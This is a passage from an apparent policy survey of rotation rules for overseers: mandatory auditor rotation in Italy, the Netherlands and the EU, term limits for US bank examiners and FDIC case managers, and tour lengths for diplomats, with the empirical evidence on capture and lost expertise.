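Florio reviewed 128 empirical studies of mandatory partner and firm rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 were favorable to rotation, 41 were unfavorable and 33 were neutral. The other 11 reached different conclusions about partner rotation than about firm rotation. Neither side can claim the support of the research as a whole. But the near tie does not mean that rotation has no effect, because the count gives a small survey the same weight as a study of tens of thousands of company accounts.

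Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, just 28 took place where rotation was mandatory. Most of the others relied on indirect evidence, usually how long a company had kept its auditor. American studies of this kind have tended to find worse accounts in the early years with an auditor. But the companies and auditors in those studies mostly chose when to part, so the early years include many relationships that began after a quarrel or a crisis.

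Some researchers instead studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, who had to find new auditors when the firm collapsed. These changes are closer to mandatory rotation because the clients had no choice. However, the new auditors knew they were replacing a discredited firm and probably examined the accounts more closely than they would after a routine change.

### Italy, where partners and firms both rotate

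In 2006 Italy began to require audit partners to leave a client after six years, in addition to the nine-year limit for firms. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) uses this overlap to compare both kinds of rotation. The study covers 227 listed companies from 2006 to 2012, with 76 mandatory changes of firm and 74 mandatory changes of partner within a firm.

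A change of firm always brings a new partner too, so their model separates the effects:

abnormal accruals = a × new partner + b × new firm + controls + fixed effects + error.

"New partner" equals 1 whenever the partner changes, and "new firm" equals 1 only if the firm changes too. Replacing only the partner therefore shifts abnormal accruals (the part of profit that may reflect manipulation) by a, while replacing the firm as well shifts them by a + b.

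New partners were associated with better accounts. On one measure, abnormal accruals fell by 36 percent of their average, from about 10 to 6.5 percent of a company's assets, and two related measures fell by 26 percent. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. The estimate of b indicated worse accounts on all three measures but was statistically significant on only one. When Horton and colleagues compared only the year of a change with the year before, the benefit of a new partner was similar, and b was not significant on any measure.

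The simplest explanation is that the new firm's lack of knowledge offset the benefit of its fresh look. Horton and colleagues also suggest that partner rotation may work in Italy only because firm rotation exists alongside it. Partners have more reason to correct mistakes when they know that a competitor, and not just colleagues, will eventually examine their files. That could explain why Gipper and colleagues found little effect from partner rotation in the US. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

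Evidence from before 2006, when only the audit firm had to change, is mostly discouraging for firm rotation. Horton and colleagues examined 63 mandatory changes of firm from 1993 to 2004 and found no improvement in the first year under a new firm. But they saw some signs of better accounts in the year before a change, which would fit the idea that a firm takes more care when a successor will check its work.

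Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) also found that Italian audit firms were more cautious in the last three of their nine years. Firms then served three-year terms and could renew twice, so the last term was the only one in which they had no renewal to win. Fear of a successor, better knowledge of the client and freedom from the need to please the client would each produce this pattern.

The large benefit of new partners in Italy also calls for some caution. The average level of abnormal accruals was more than twice the median, so a minority of companies with extreme figures strongly influenced the average.

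### What changes in the audit report

Since 2017, European auditors have had to publish the "key audit matters" for each listed company. These are the issues discussed with the company's board that required significant attention and that the auditor considered most important. The value of a recently acquired business is a typical example. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, used these lists to see whether new auditors look at different things. The study covers 1,542 companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022, with 555 changes of audit firm and 1,089 changes of partner within a firm.

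| Average per audit report | No change | New partner, same firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key audit matters | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Not in the previous year's report | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Dropped since the previous year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Share that were new | 19% | 22% | 37% |

The share of new topics rose by 18 percentage points with a new firm and by 3 points with a new partner, after adjusting for company size, audit fees and other factors. The results were similar for mandatory and voluntary changes.

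Federsel attributes the gap to a firm's shared methods and continuing team, which make a new partner likely to see the same risks as the previous partner. Federsel cites studies in South Africa and China that also found that changing the firm altered the topics more than changing the partner did. In Norway, however, changing the partner reduced the number of topics, while changing the firm had no effect on it.

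A new firm's list of topics may be different without being better. New firms dropped about as many topics as they added, and some of the dropped topics may have been real problems that the old firm understood. Two firms may also describe the same risk differently. Federsel's study shows that a new firm looks at the company differently, as a fresh look requires, but not that it finds more errors.

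This also makes the conflict with the Italian results less serious than it appears. Horton and colleagues measured the accounts, while Federsel measured what auditors reported about their own work. A new firm could focus on different risks and still accept the same figures, and a new partner could insist on more cautious estimates for a risk already listed.

### First-year audits in the Netherlands

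Many Dutch companies changed audit firms before they had to. In 2012 the Netherlands adopted its own eight-year limit, which it later postponed and then dropped in favor of the EU rule. Of the 114 listed companies that de Jong and colleagues studied, 74 changed firms at least once between the 2012 and 2016 financial years.

De Jong and colleagues searched the companies' annual reports for seven possible signs of a strict auditor, such as late publication or a refusal to approve the accounts without reservations. Only one sign, a profit warning or asset write-down, was related to rotation. It was less likely in the old firm's last year, with a probability of about 7 percent in their model, compared with about 17 percent in an ordinary year. This could mean that departing auditors make less effort, the opposite of the effect a successor check should have. But with seven signs and several kinds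 of year to compare, one such result could easily arise by chance.

The study is better known for concluding that errors are more likely in a new firm's first year. That conclusion comes from the survey, in which 57 percent of respondents agreed that the risk was higher, not from a count of actual errors. The table shows some of the other answers. The remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

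| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum term for audit firms is desirable | 66% | 26% |
| The EU rules reduce excessive familiarity | 70% | 19% |
| The EU rules strengthen independence | 61% | 24% |
| The EU rules increase audit quality | 39% | 35% |
| Audit quality is higher in a new firm's first year | 21% | 43% |
| The risk of errors is higher in a new firm's first year | 57% | 18% |

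Respondents supported a time limit even though many were auditors, who had generally opposed one. They were much less sure that it led to better audits. Their concern about the first year is plausible because some of them had experienced such changes from both sides, and the audit reports offer some support for it. In at least 17 first-year audits, or 23 percent, the auditor listed being new to the company as a key audit matter. Such entries would also look like new topics in a study such as Federsel's, although they reflect the auditor's inexperience rather than a problem at the company.

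### Fees and the cost of switching

Audit firms compete hardest for the largest companies, and many offer a discount to win them. Among the Dutch companies in the AEX, an index of the 25 largest on the Amsterdam exchange, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4 percent in the new firm's first year. De Jong and colleagues call this the "trophy client effect." At other listed companies the average fee rose by 16.3 percent, but the median rose by only 0.9 percent, so a few large increases account for most of the average rise. One survey respondent claimed that firms often charged new clients half of what the audit cost to perform.

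The first year is also when an audit requires the most work. About 68 percent of respondents agreed that the audit firm's costs were higher that year, and 9 percent disagreed. The company also has to pay for a bidding process and for the time its staff spend explaining the business to the new auditors. An audit firm that earns less for more work either accepts a loss or cuts back on the audit. At least one Dutch company told its shareholders that it had used the change of firm to reduce its audit to the legal minimum.

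Discounts can also affect independence. Suppose a firm loses $300,000 on a new client in the first year and expects to earn $100,000 in each of the following nine. At the end of the first year, it would lose $900,000 in future profits if the client dismissed it. With rotation, this amount shrinks as the limit approaches, but it is high again for each new firm. A client therefore has the most power over its auditor in the early years, when the auditor also knows the least about the client. Without a limit, the amount at stake would be even larger, so discounts are a reason to expect less from firm rotation, but not to think it makes dependence worse overall.

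### Whether rotation helps smaller audit firms

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, dominate the audits of large companies. In 2011 these "Big Four" had more than 85 percent of the market in most EU countries. The European Commission expected rotation to create openings for other audit firms. Critics replied that large companies would move from one of the four to another, since smaller firms often lack the international networks and specialists needed. Frequent bidding might also favor the Big Four, because they can better afford to prepare bids that fail.

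In Federsel's data, 72 percent of the changes were from one Big Four firm to another. Another 14 percent were from a Big Four firm to a smaller one, and 7 percent went the other way. Among companies that changed auditors, the Big Four's share therefore fell from 86 to 78 percent. Federsel sees this as a possible sign that the reform has reduced their dominance. But some companies might have moved to smaller firms without the rule, perhaps to save money.

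A 2026 paper by Ennis, *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, addresses this problem by treating the EU rule as an experiment. It compares the companies that had to rotate with three groups whose rules did not change in the same way: European companies that are not publicly held, American companies, and companies in Italy, which already had firm rotation. The logic of such a comparison is

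effect of the rule = change in concentration where the rule is new − change in the comparison group.

As a hypothetical example, if the Big Four's share fell by 8 percentage points among companies newly subject to the rule and by 6 in the comparison group, the rule would account for only 2 points of the decline. Ennis estimates that the reduction the Commission wanted was "limited or absent."

None of the three comparison groups is ideal. Private companies are usually simpler to audit, and American companies operate under different laws. Using all three helps because they have different weaknesses. The conclusion also agrees with the Dutch evidence from De Jong and colleagues, who found that the market was as concentrated as before and that several smaller firms had stopped auditing listed companies, partly because of the cost of regulation. An earlier Bocconi University study found that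 decades of rotation in Italy had done little for medium-sized firms.

If the same four firms keep exchanging clients, the successor's check on its predecessor's work may also weaken. A firm that exposes a competitor's mistakes today may hand one of its own clients to that competitor next year. The Big Four could therefore start reviewing each other's past work leniently, even without an explicit agreement. No study described here has tested this, although Italian competition authorities found in 2000 that large audit firms had colluded on fees.

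### Independence in fact and in appearance

Audit researchers distinguish between independence in fact, where the client does not influence the auditor's judgment, and independence in appearance, where outsiders have good reason to believe this. A rule can improve one without the other. Investors may trust a new firm more even if it approves the same accounts, or they may not notice that a new partner is stricter.

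Horton and colleagues tested how rotation appears to investors by measuring how strongly a company's share returns moved with its reported profit. If investors trust the figures, a change in profit should affect the share price more. Compared with years without any rotation, this response was stronger when only the partner changed and weaker when both the partner and the firm changed. Investors seemed to see a new partner as an improvement and a new firm as a risk. But neither kind of rotation made a difference when the researchers compared only the year of a change with the year before, so the evidence is fragile.

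The Dutch survey suggests the opposite about the appearance of independence. While 61 percent of respondents thought the EU rules strengthened independence, only 27 percent agreed that a new firm was more independent in its first year. Both answers can be right if a time limit affects auditors throughout their term, or if most of the effect comes from other rules, such as the ban on selling certain services to audit clients. Respondents may also approve of the rule in principle but not have seen it change much in practice.

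The length of the limit also seems to affect how independent auditors appear. Quick and Schmidt (2018), cited by Federsel, found that firm rotation had no overall effect on perceived independence, but that people considered an auditor more independent after 10 years than after 24. A country that allows the longest extension may therefore lose some of the public confidence the rule was meant to create.

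Confidence in audits has value of its own, because investors who distrust an honest audit may refuse to put money into a sound company. But confidence that exceeds the quality of the audit harms investors by leading them to rely on accounts they ought to question. When Albuquerque said that the EU's rules had improved audit quality, independence and competition, the support cited was feedback from stakeholders. Such feedback is reasonable evidence that people trust the rules, but much weaker evidence that auditors now catch more errors. Ennis's estimates suggest that the feedback may be wrong about competition.

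## Bank examiners

Bank examiners study many of the same accounts as auditors, but they work for the government, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot simply hire another. In the United States, three federal agencies share the work with state banking departments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks.

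Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some smaller ones. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes how this works. At a small bank, a team arrives, examines the whole business and leaves. A large bank has a team of examiners assigned to it all year, sometimes on the bank's premises. The team examines one activity after another and summarizes its findings in an annual report.

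Examiners rate a bank on six things: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the rating its name, CAMELS. Each part receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and so does the bank as a whole. Examiners decide how much each part should count toward the overall grade, so it is not an average.

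A bank rated 3 or worse can usually expect enforcement action, which ranges from a written commitment to fix its problems to a cease-and-desist order or a fine. The rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge with another bank. A bank therefore benefits greatly from a lenient examiner. Because ratings are confidential, depositors and investors cannot see when a rating is too generous.

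### Who has to move on

Most large supervisors limit how long one person may lead the oversight of a large bank.

| Supervisor | Role | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Lead supervisors of large banks | 5 years |
| OCC | Examiners in charge of large banks | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiners in charge of large banks | 5 years |
| FDIC | Case managers for large banks | No limit |
| European Central Bank | Coordinators of supervisory teams | 3 to 5 years |
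| EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority, from 2028 | Coordinators of supervisory teams | Not specified in the 2025 draft |

The OCC justifies its rotation policy as a way to train examiners and broaden their expertise, as well as to keep them objective. The training argument is reasonable, because an examiner who has seen how several banks manage their cash can better tell when one is doing it badly.

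The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise some high-risk financial companies that operate in at least six member states, using a joint team of AMLA and national staff for each company. AMLA's *Article 12 The JST Coordinator*, part of a draft published in December 2025, makes the team's coordinator "subject to a rotation principle." AMLA may keep a coordinator longer if it records a good reason, such as continuity when the coordinator has relevant knowledge or experience. Almost any coordinator who has done the job for several years would qualify, so the exception could largely cancel the rule. The final draft, from July 2026, keeps coordinator rotation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026). The European Commission still has to adopt it.

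### The dispute over case managers

The FDIC's case managers work from regional offices. They review examination reports, adjust the plan for supervising each bank, and coordinate the agency's communications with it. A case manager can stay with a bank after its examiner in charge reaches the five-year limit.

GAO questioned this arrangement after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. Its staff interviewed 109 examiners at the three federal agencies. At two of the four FDIC-supervised banks they asked about, examiners said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not know findings were missing until seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners at two banks also described biased behavior by case managers, including possibly improper informal meetings with the bank. GAO recommended that the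 FDIC require case managers to rotate.

This evidence is narrower than the figure of 109 suggests. The figure covers all three agencies, GAO did not choose the examiners to be representative, and the complaints about bias came from only two banks. GAO also doesn't link the incidents to how long a case manager had served, which is what a time limit would change. In one case, managers added a violation to a report without giving supporting evidence. That hurt the bank, so it suggests too little supervision of managers rather than capture by the bank.

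The FDIC rejected the recommendation, saying that case managers themselves guard against capture and help keep examinations consistent with policy. They visit banks only for occasional meetings, and the FDIC said it was unclear which positions at the other two agencies GAO was comparing them with. The agency also objected that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO had promised those examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, so the FDIC never learned the details and could not respond to them.

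GAO answered that its 2020 study had looked at the capture of examiners, and that case managers do serve as a check on examiners. The new interviews raised the question of who checks the case managers.

Working at a distance from the bank gives a case manager fewer chances to become friendly with its staff. But a case manager who can influence the final report is a valuable ally for the bank, especially if they stay in the job while examiners come and go. Rotating only the examiner may then achieve little, much as rotating only one of the two overseers did in the emissions experiment by Shen and colleagues.

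A case manager who stays can also preserve knowledge of the bank when the examiner leaves. The FDIC could keep much of this benefit under a rotation rule by replacing the two at different times. If each served five years and the replacements came two and a half years apart, the two would never both be new to the bank.

GAO's original recommendation covered all case managers, but the final version covers only those responsible for the FDIC's Continuous Examination Process, which is for large and complex banks. In March 2024, that program had 55 banks, and the FDIC supervised another 2,853 through periodic examinations. If every bank had one case manager at a time and each served exactly five years, the original rule would have required about 580 handovers a year. The narrower rule would require 11, so its burden would be small.

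The final wording asks the FDIC only to "consider" a rotation requirement. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 8 letter to the FDIC's chairman, still listed the recommendation as open and a priority. By then the FDIC had adopted procedures that require managers to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to its findings. These procedures directly address the best-documented complaint without requiring anyone to rotate. They weaken the case for rotation, though they would not stop a case manager from holding informal meetings or going easy on a bank when planning its supervision.

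### How much a rating depends on the examiner

At many smaller American banks, a different person may lead each examination. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) uses these changes to measure how much a bank's rating depends on the lead examiner. An April 2024 version of the paper, titled *Noisy Experts?*, covers 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners from 1998 to early 2020.

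For each examination, they calculate

discretion = actual rating − rating predicted from the bank's finances, state and quarter.

A positive number means the examiner was stricter than expected. In any one examination, this could reflect a real problem that the financial figures don't show, such as a reckless chief executive. But examiners within a state are assigned almost at random, so none of them should keep getting banks that are worse than they look. If an examiner's ratings are consistently strict across many banks, they probably reflect the examiner's own strictness.

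Examiners differ substantially in strictness. After a correction for chance, their average strictness has a standard deviation of 0.135 rating points, compared with 0.48 points for a single bank's ratings over time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2 percent chance of getting a 3 or worse because of which examiner it gets, and a 5 percent chance of getting a 1.

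These errors affect how banks behave. To isolate their effect, Agarwal and colleagues used each examiner's strictness at other banks, which should be unrelated to the condition of the bank being rated. They estimate that a rating one full point worse raises a bank's main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year and cuts its loan growth by 9.7 points. Effects of similar size lasted two to three years, though the later estimates are less precise. An examiner's leniency can therefore still affect a bank after the examiner has left.

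This suggests that rotation has a benefit unrelated to capture. If one examiner does all ten of a bank's annual examinations, the standard deviation of the bank's average error is 0.135 points. With two examiners who each serve five years, it falls to about 0.095 (0.135/√2), and with ten examiners to about 0.043. Rotation evens out a bank's luck in which examiners it gets, even if every examiner is honest and never changes.

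But frequent changes of examiner make ratings harder to predict. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks held more capital and lent less in states where examiners had recently departed further from expected ratings in either direction. The banks seem to have been guarding against a harsh examiner. This caution might make banks safer, but it also leaves some good borrowers without a loan. A fixed five-year term falls between the two extremes, since the bank knows its examiner for most of that time.

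The differences between examiners also make it hard to tell whether a new examiner is catching problems the previous one overlooked. If an agency replaces one examiner with another at random, the gap in their strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.19 points (0.135 × √2). A bank's rating may get worse after a handover just because the new examiner is strict with everyone. Only an average over many handovers could show whether the departing examiners had become too friendly with the banks.

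Management quality is the most subjective of the six parts of the overall rating, yet it accounts for nearly half the weight. Examiners judge it partly from meetings with the managers. If a long relationship makes examiners lenient, the leniency would probably do the most harm in this part of the rating. Subjective judgment is also useful, however. Silicon Valley Bank received an overall 3 before it collapsed because examiners gave its management a 3, although they gave every other part a 2.

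Examiners' discretion helped predict which banks would get into trouble, beyond what a simple model based on financial figures could do. But the examiners who used the most discretion predicted no better than the others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest moderate limits on how much weight examiners can give to each part of the rating. Such limits would reduce differences between examiners without reassigning any of them, but would do little to stop an examiner from giving a friendly bank better grades on each part.

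### When state and federal agencies take turns

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), an earlier paper by Agarwal and other co-authors, studied banks that state and federal agencies take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital.

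These results do not test whether familiarity makes supervisors lenient. The agencies take turns regardless of how long any examiner has known the bank, and a state examiner may be lenient on a first visit. The difference seems to come from the agencies themselves, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to incentives at state agencies that favor lenient ratings. Term limits for individual state examiners would leave those incentives in place.

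The results raise doubts about whether the successor check works between agencies. A state examiner knew that a federal team would soon see the same bank and could expose an overly generous rating. If this prospect were a strong deterrent, state examiners should have been about as strict as federal ones. They were still more lenient, perhaps because a federal downgrade did little harm to the career of someone at a different agency, whereas the Argentine loan officers shared an employer with their successors. But state examiners might have been even more lenient without the check.

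Strictness differs less between agencies than between individual examiners. In the 2024 study, federal examiners' ratings were only 0.07 points stricter on average than state examiners' ratings. Strictness varied about as much within each of the two groups as it did across all examiners.

### What closeness to a bank adds

The case against moving examiners depends on how much they learn by being close to a bank. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve carried out all of them, so differences between agencies could not distort the results.

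They predicted each company's rating from its previous rating and its financial figures, with stock market data for companies that had them, and measured

deviation = actual rating − predicted rating, rounded to a whole grade.

The predictions accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret the rest as largely reflecting the examiners' judgment and information they had gathered themselves. If that is right, ratings should differ more from the predictions when examiners are better placed to learn something the public data don't show.

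The deviations followed this pattern. On average, they were 0.027 grades larger when the examination took place on site, equivalent to 27 more one-grade deviations per 1,000 examinations, and 0.033 grades smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the bank. The advantage of being on site was concentrated at privately held banks and was small at banks with traded shares, about which investors and analysts already publish a great deal.

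The effects are small, and the measure has a serious limitation for studying capture because it reflects the size of a deviation but not its direction. An examiner who gives a friendly bank an undeserved 1 deviates from the prediction just as much as one who discovers a hidden problem. Nearby examiners may know more, but they may also be more familiar with the people who run the bank. The concentration at private banks fits the information explanation well, though personal ties could also matter more at a small local bank than at a large listed one.

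Bank outcomes after unexpected ratings support the idea that leniency does harm. When an examiner was one grade stricter than predicted, the bank reduced its assets by 5.9 percent. When an examiner was more lenient than predicted, the bank's share of bad loans later rose by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.3 percent. Either the examiner had overlooked a problem or the good rating had encouraged the bank to take more risk.

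Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that examiners as a group became more or less strict over time. Ratings were 0.28 grades better than predicted at their most lenient point, during the global financial crisis, and 0.08 grades worse in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law. Examiners became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Rotation can do little about these shifts, because an examiner's successor is likely to have become more lenient or strict too.

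### The missing test of tenure

None of these studies set out to test whether an examiner becomes more lenient after several years at the same bank, which is the main question about rotation. Agarwal and colleagues leave out the largest banks, where one person may stay in charge for five years, because their method needs examiners who change regularly. Beyhaghi and colleagues study where examiners work and how strict they are, but an examiner's distance from a bank doesn't show how long they have worked with it. Evidence on tenure seems very scarce, and the five-year limits rest mostly on analogy with other kinds of oversight.

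The agencies have the records to run such a test. They know who led each examination and what happened to the bank afterward. A basic version would estimate

deviation = β × years with this bank + examiner effect + bank effect + year effect + error.

The three effects control for each examiner's usual strictness, lasting differences between banks, and shifts in the general mood. A negative β would mean that ratings become more generous as the relationship gets longer.

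Even that would not prove capture, because an examiner who gets to know a sound bank may be right to trust it more. A better test is whether ratings become worse at predicting trouble, which Hertzberg and colleagues used to judge loan officers in Argentina. An agency could also compare the management grade with the capital grade. If only the management grade improved over the years and then dropped when a new examiner arrived, familiarity would be a likely explanation.

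Outside researchers can't easily do this work, because ratings and examiners' names are confidential. Federal Reserve employees helped write both recent studies, so a test from inside the system is realistic.

### A new team at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. During 2021 it outgrew the Federal Reserve's program for regional banks, those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and moved to the program for larger banks, where a largely new supervisory team took over. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own work describes the transition as slow. The bank kept its satisfactory ratings from the old program until August 2022, more than a year after the move.

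Supervisors began an informal enforcement action in July 2022, but GAO reports that they had not completed it when the bank failed the following March. The new team had to learn about a bank that was changing quickly and build its own case before it could justify a downgrade. A team that had followed the bank for years might have acted sooner.

The change of teams seems to have brought a fresh look at the bank as well as a delay. The new team's first reviews found serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management and its plans for a cash shortage, although the previous team had considered the bank satisfactory. Had the previous team stayed, it might have acted later than the new one did, since supervisors had been raising concerns since 2018 without taking enforcement action.

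The case is only a rough guide to mandatory rotation because the bank's size triggered the change, most of the team left together, and the bank moved to a different rating system at the same time. A rule that replaces only the lead examiner would keep more of the team's knowledge. GAO points to another possible cause of the delay, which is that the Federal Reserve had only guidance, not enforceable standards, for how banks should manage risk.

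AMLA has prepared for part of this problem. When a company moves between national and EU supervision, the old supervisor must hand over its full supervisory history (AMLA, 2026). This should save the new team from rediscovering old problems. But the supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank had access to earlier findings and still needed time to decide how serious they were.

### What happens when examiners leave

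The savings and loan industry in Texas shows how much damage losing examiners can do. Savings and loans took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983 the regional office that supervised them in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff refused to move, and for some time the office could not examine institutions as often as before.

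*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treated the move as a natural experiment because the industry's condition had not caused it. Savings and loans in the affected states grew faster and took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

Rotation would rarely cut examinations so sharply, and these results show the harm from having too few examiners rather than unfamiliar ones. They still matter for any rule that forces people to relocate, because the Texas case suggests that the NRC was right to fear resignations when it put off moving its resident inspectors. An agency can avoid much of that risk by rotating examiners among banks in the same city, as long as there are enough of them.

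Distance can weaken oversight even when no examiners resign. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, which found that banks took more risk after supervisors closed nearby offices and had to travel farther. An agency that sends examiners outside their home region to break up local ties may therefore supervise banks less effectively.

American agencies are now losing examiners for reasons unrelated to rotation. *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) describes a survey in which 35 percent of bank leaders said that their latest examiner was less experienced than those of previous years. Among banks supervised mainly by the FDIC, the figure was 42 percent. The complaint seems at least partly fair, since the FDIC division that deals with the most complex institutions lost more than a fifth of its staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC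 staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. But bankers may also call an examiner inexperienced just because they miss a more accommodating predecessor.

This turnover weakens the case for a time limit on case managers. As with resident inspectors at nuclear plants, a limit adds less protection when turnover is high. It would also require experienced replacements when the FDIC has fewer of them. GAO's recommendation now applies only to the Continuous Examination program, which the FDIC planned to shrink in 2026. The few case managers who have stayed with the same large bank throughout are the hardest to replace, but GAO is also most concerned about their independence.

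## Diplomats

Foreign ministries call capture "clientitis," "localitis" or going native, the charge that a diplomat has begun to argue for the host country instead of the country that sent them. It does harm differently from the capture of a bank examiner or a nuclear inspector, because diplomats don't license or punish the host government. They report on it, negotiate with it and advise their own leaders about it, so the damage comes through slanted reports and soft advice. Leaders can use other channels, such as the host country's embassy in their own capital, which limits how far one diplomat can mislead them.

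Ambassadors have some direct power over other officials from their own country. *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis 2021) describes how Barbara Bodine, the US ambassador to Yemen, used it after al-Qaeda bombed an American warship there in October 2000. Bodine insisted that the FBI send fewer investigators, with smaller weapons, and eventually barred their chief from the country. This may have looked like clientitis to the FBI. Bodine argued that "our actions must not subvert our goals," and that the United States could achieve little in Yemen without working relations with its government.

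Clientitis is hard to identify. A restatement may reveal an auditor's mistake, and a default may reveal a loan officer's, but later events rarely show whether an ambassador gave the host country's interests too much weight. The accusation can also be a way to dismiss bad news. In the 1974 memo *Improvement of the Foreign Service*, Davis, who headed the US diplomatic corps' personnel system, conceded that diplomats accused of clientitis were sometimes guilty, but added that at other times they had been "reporting unwelcome realities." When the US envoy Foote resigned over the deportation of Haitian migrants, an opinion piece in UnHerd called it a "classic case" of clientitis. Yet Foote had pointed out in his letter that gangs had made Haiti so dangerous that American officials there had to stay in secure compounds.

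### How long American diplomats stay

American ambassadors normally serve three years at a post. Malis describes this as a strong but informal norm, with occasional two-year tours in dangerous places such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Other officers typically serve two or three years. The Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps, also limits officers to eight consecutive years in the United States. An ambassador writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) wanted stricter enforcement of such rules, partly because officers who stay in Washington can lose the perspective they should bring to policy.

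*Tours of Duty in the Foreign Service* (Rood, 1966), a State Department memo now in the CIA's online reading room, set out the arguments for long and short tours for a working group. Long tours give officers time to learn the country and its language, and they save on moving costs. Short tours let the department fill urgent vacancies across more than 300 posts, give officers a chance of promotion, and spare them long stays in unhealthy or isolated places.

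Capture comes up only in passing in the memo, where Rood noted that a tour of three or four years avoids the question of "losing perspective" through long residence in one country. Much as in Japan's ministries, the department moved its staff mainly for other reasons, so the length of a tour is weak evidence of how long a diplomat can stay before clientitis sets in.

Many officers also left before their tours ended. The table covers senior and mid-career officers who left overseas posts in 1965, and it counts a departure as early only if the officer had more than a few months left to serve.

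| Assigned tour | Number of tours | Left early | Average time served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 175 | 26% | 23.6 months |
| 3 years | 136 | 46% | 29.7 months |
| 4 years | 212 | 58% | 37.4 months |

The average stay was 34.3 months, although the department had assigned almost 60 percent of officers to tours of four years or more. About half of the early departures had unavoidable causes, such as illness. Rood wanted to raise the average to three years, partly to answer critics who compared the Foreign Service to a merry-go-round.

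Rood estimated that officers lost up to two months of working time with each transfer, one month to the move itself and the equivalent of another to reduced effectiveness in the surrounding year. That is about 6 percent of a three-year tour and 4 percent of a four-year one.

### One-year tours in Afghanistan

By the same estimate, a transfer would take up 17 percent of a one-year tour. American officials commonly served for a year in Afghanistan during the two decades the United States spent trying to rebuild the country. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction reported in *What We Need to Learn* (2021) that the result was an "annual lobotomy." Staff kept leaving, and their successors started from scratch and made the same mistakes.

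This is the strongest evidence of the harm rotation can do in diplomacy and aid work. If it takes one to two years to learn a single nuclear plant, an official posted for one year to a foreign country at war would probably leave before becoming fully useful. An office that replaces its staff every year would always be run by people who are still learning. Good files help only if newcomers have time to read them and know which ones matter.

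The evidence is limited because the inspector general had no similar mission with longer tours for comparison. The report also found that many staff were poorly trained or lacked the right qualifications, which longer tours alone would not have fixed. Hardship probably explains the short tours better than fear of clientitis does. In 1966 the State Department gave senior and mid-career officers 18-month tours only in Vietnam, where their families could not join them.

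Posts can avoid some of the loss even when tours are short. Rood's working group proposed a rule against transferring too many key officers from a post at once. If half of an office's staff leave every six months, it always has someone who remembers the previous six months, though nobody who remembers the year before last.

### Kissinger's transfers between regions

Ordinary rotation often moves a diplomat to another country in the same region, where the language and many of the issues are the same. In the mid-1970s Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, tried to move officers out of their regions. The program became known as GLOP, which stands for "global outlook policy" in the State Department's *Abbreviations and Terms*.

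Kissinger explained the underlying complaint to senior staff at a meeting in the fall of 1974, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that an ambassador "sees himself as the spokesman of the country he is accredited to," and that officers drafting cables gave too much weight to getting along with foreign governments. His main example was Portugal, where a coup had overthrown the dictatorship that April. The embassy's reports seemed designed to calm everyone down, and he regretted not having taken a tougher line there.

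Others at the meeting had different explanations for the poor reports from Portugal. One suggested bad leadership at the embassy, another suggested censorship, and a third thought an earlier ambassador would have done better. None of these explanations requires sympathy for the host country. Kissinger was also annoyed by officials with the opposite fault, who wanted to lecture the governments of Chile and South Africa. He thought officials lacked a view of the national interest as a whole, and clientitis was only part of that problem.

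Moving diplomats between regions makes sense if the problem is that they adopt the outlook of the governments they deal with. An officer who has come to see the Middle East as Arab governments do would keep that view after a move from Cairo to Damascus, but might question it after three years in Brazil. However, the officer's Arabic would be useless during those years. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem when its officials moved to posts outside nuclear regulation.

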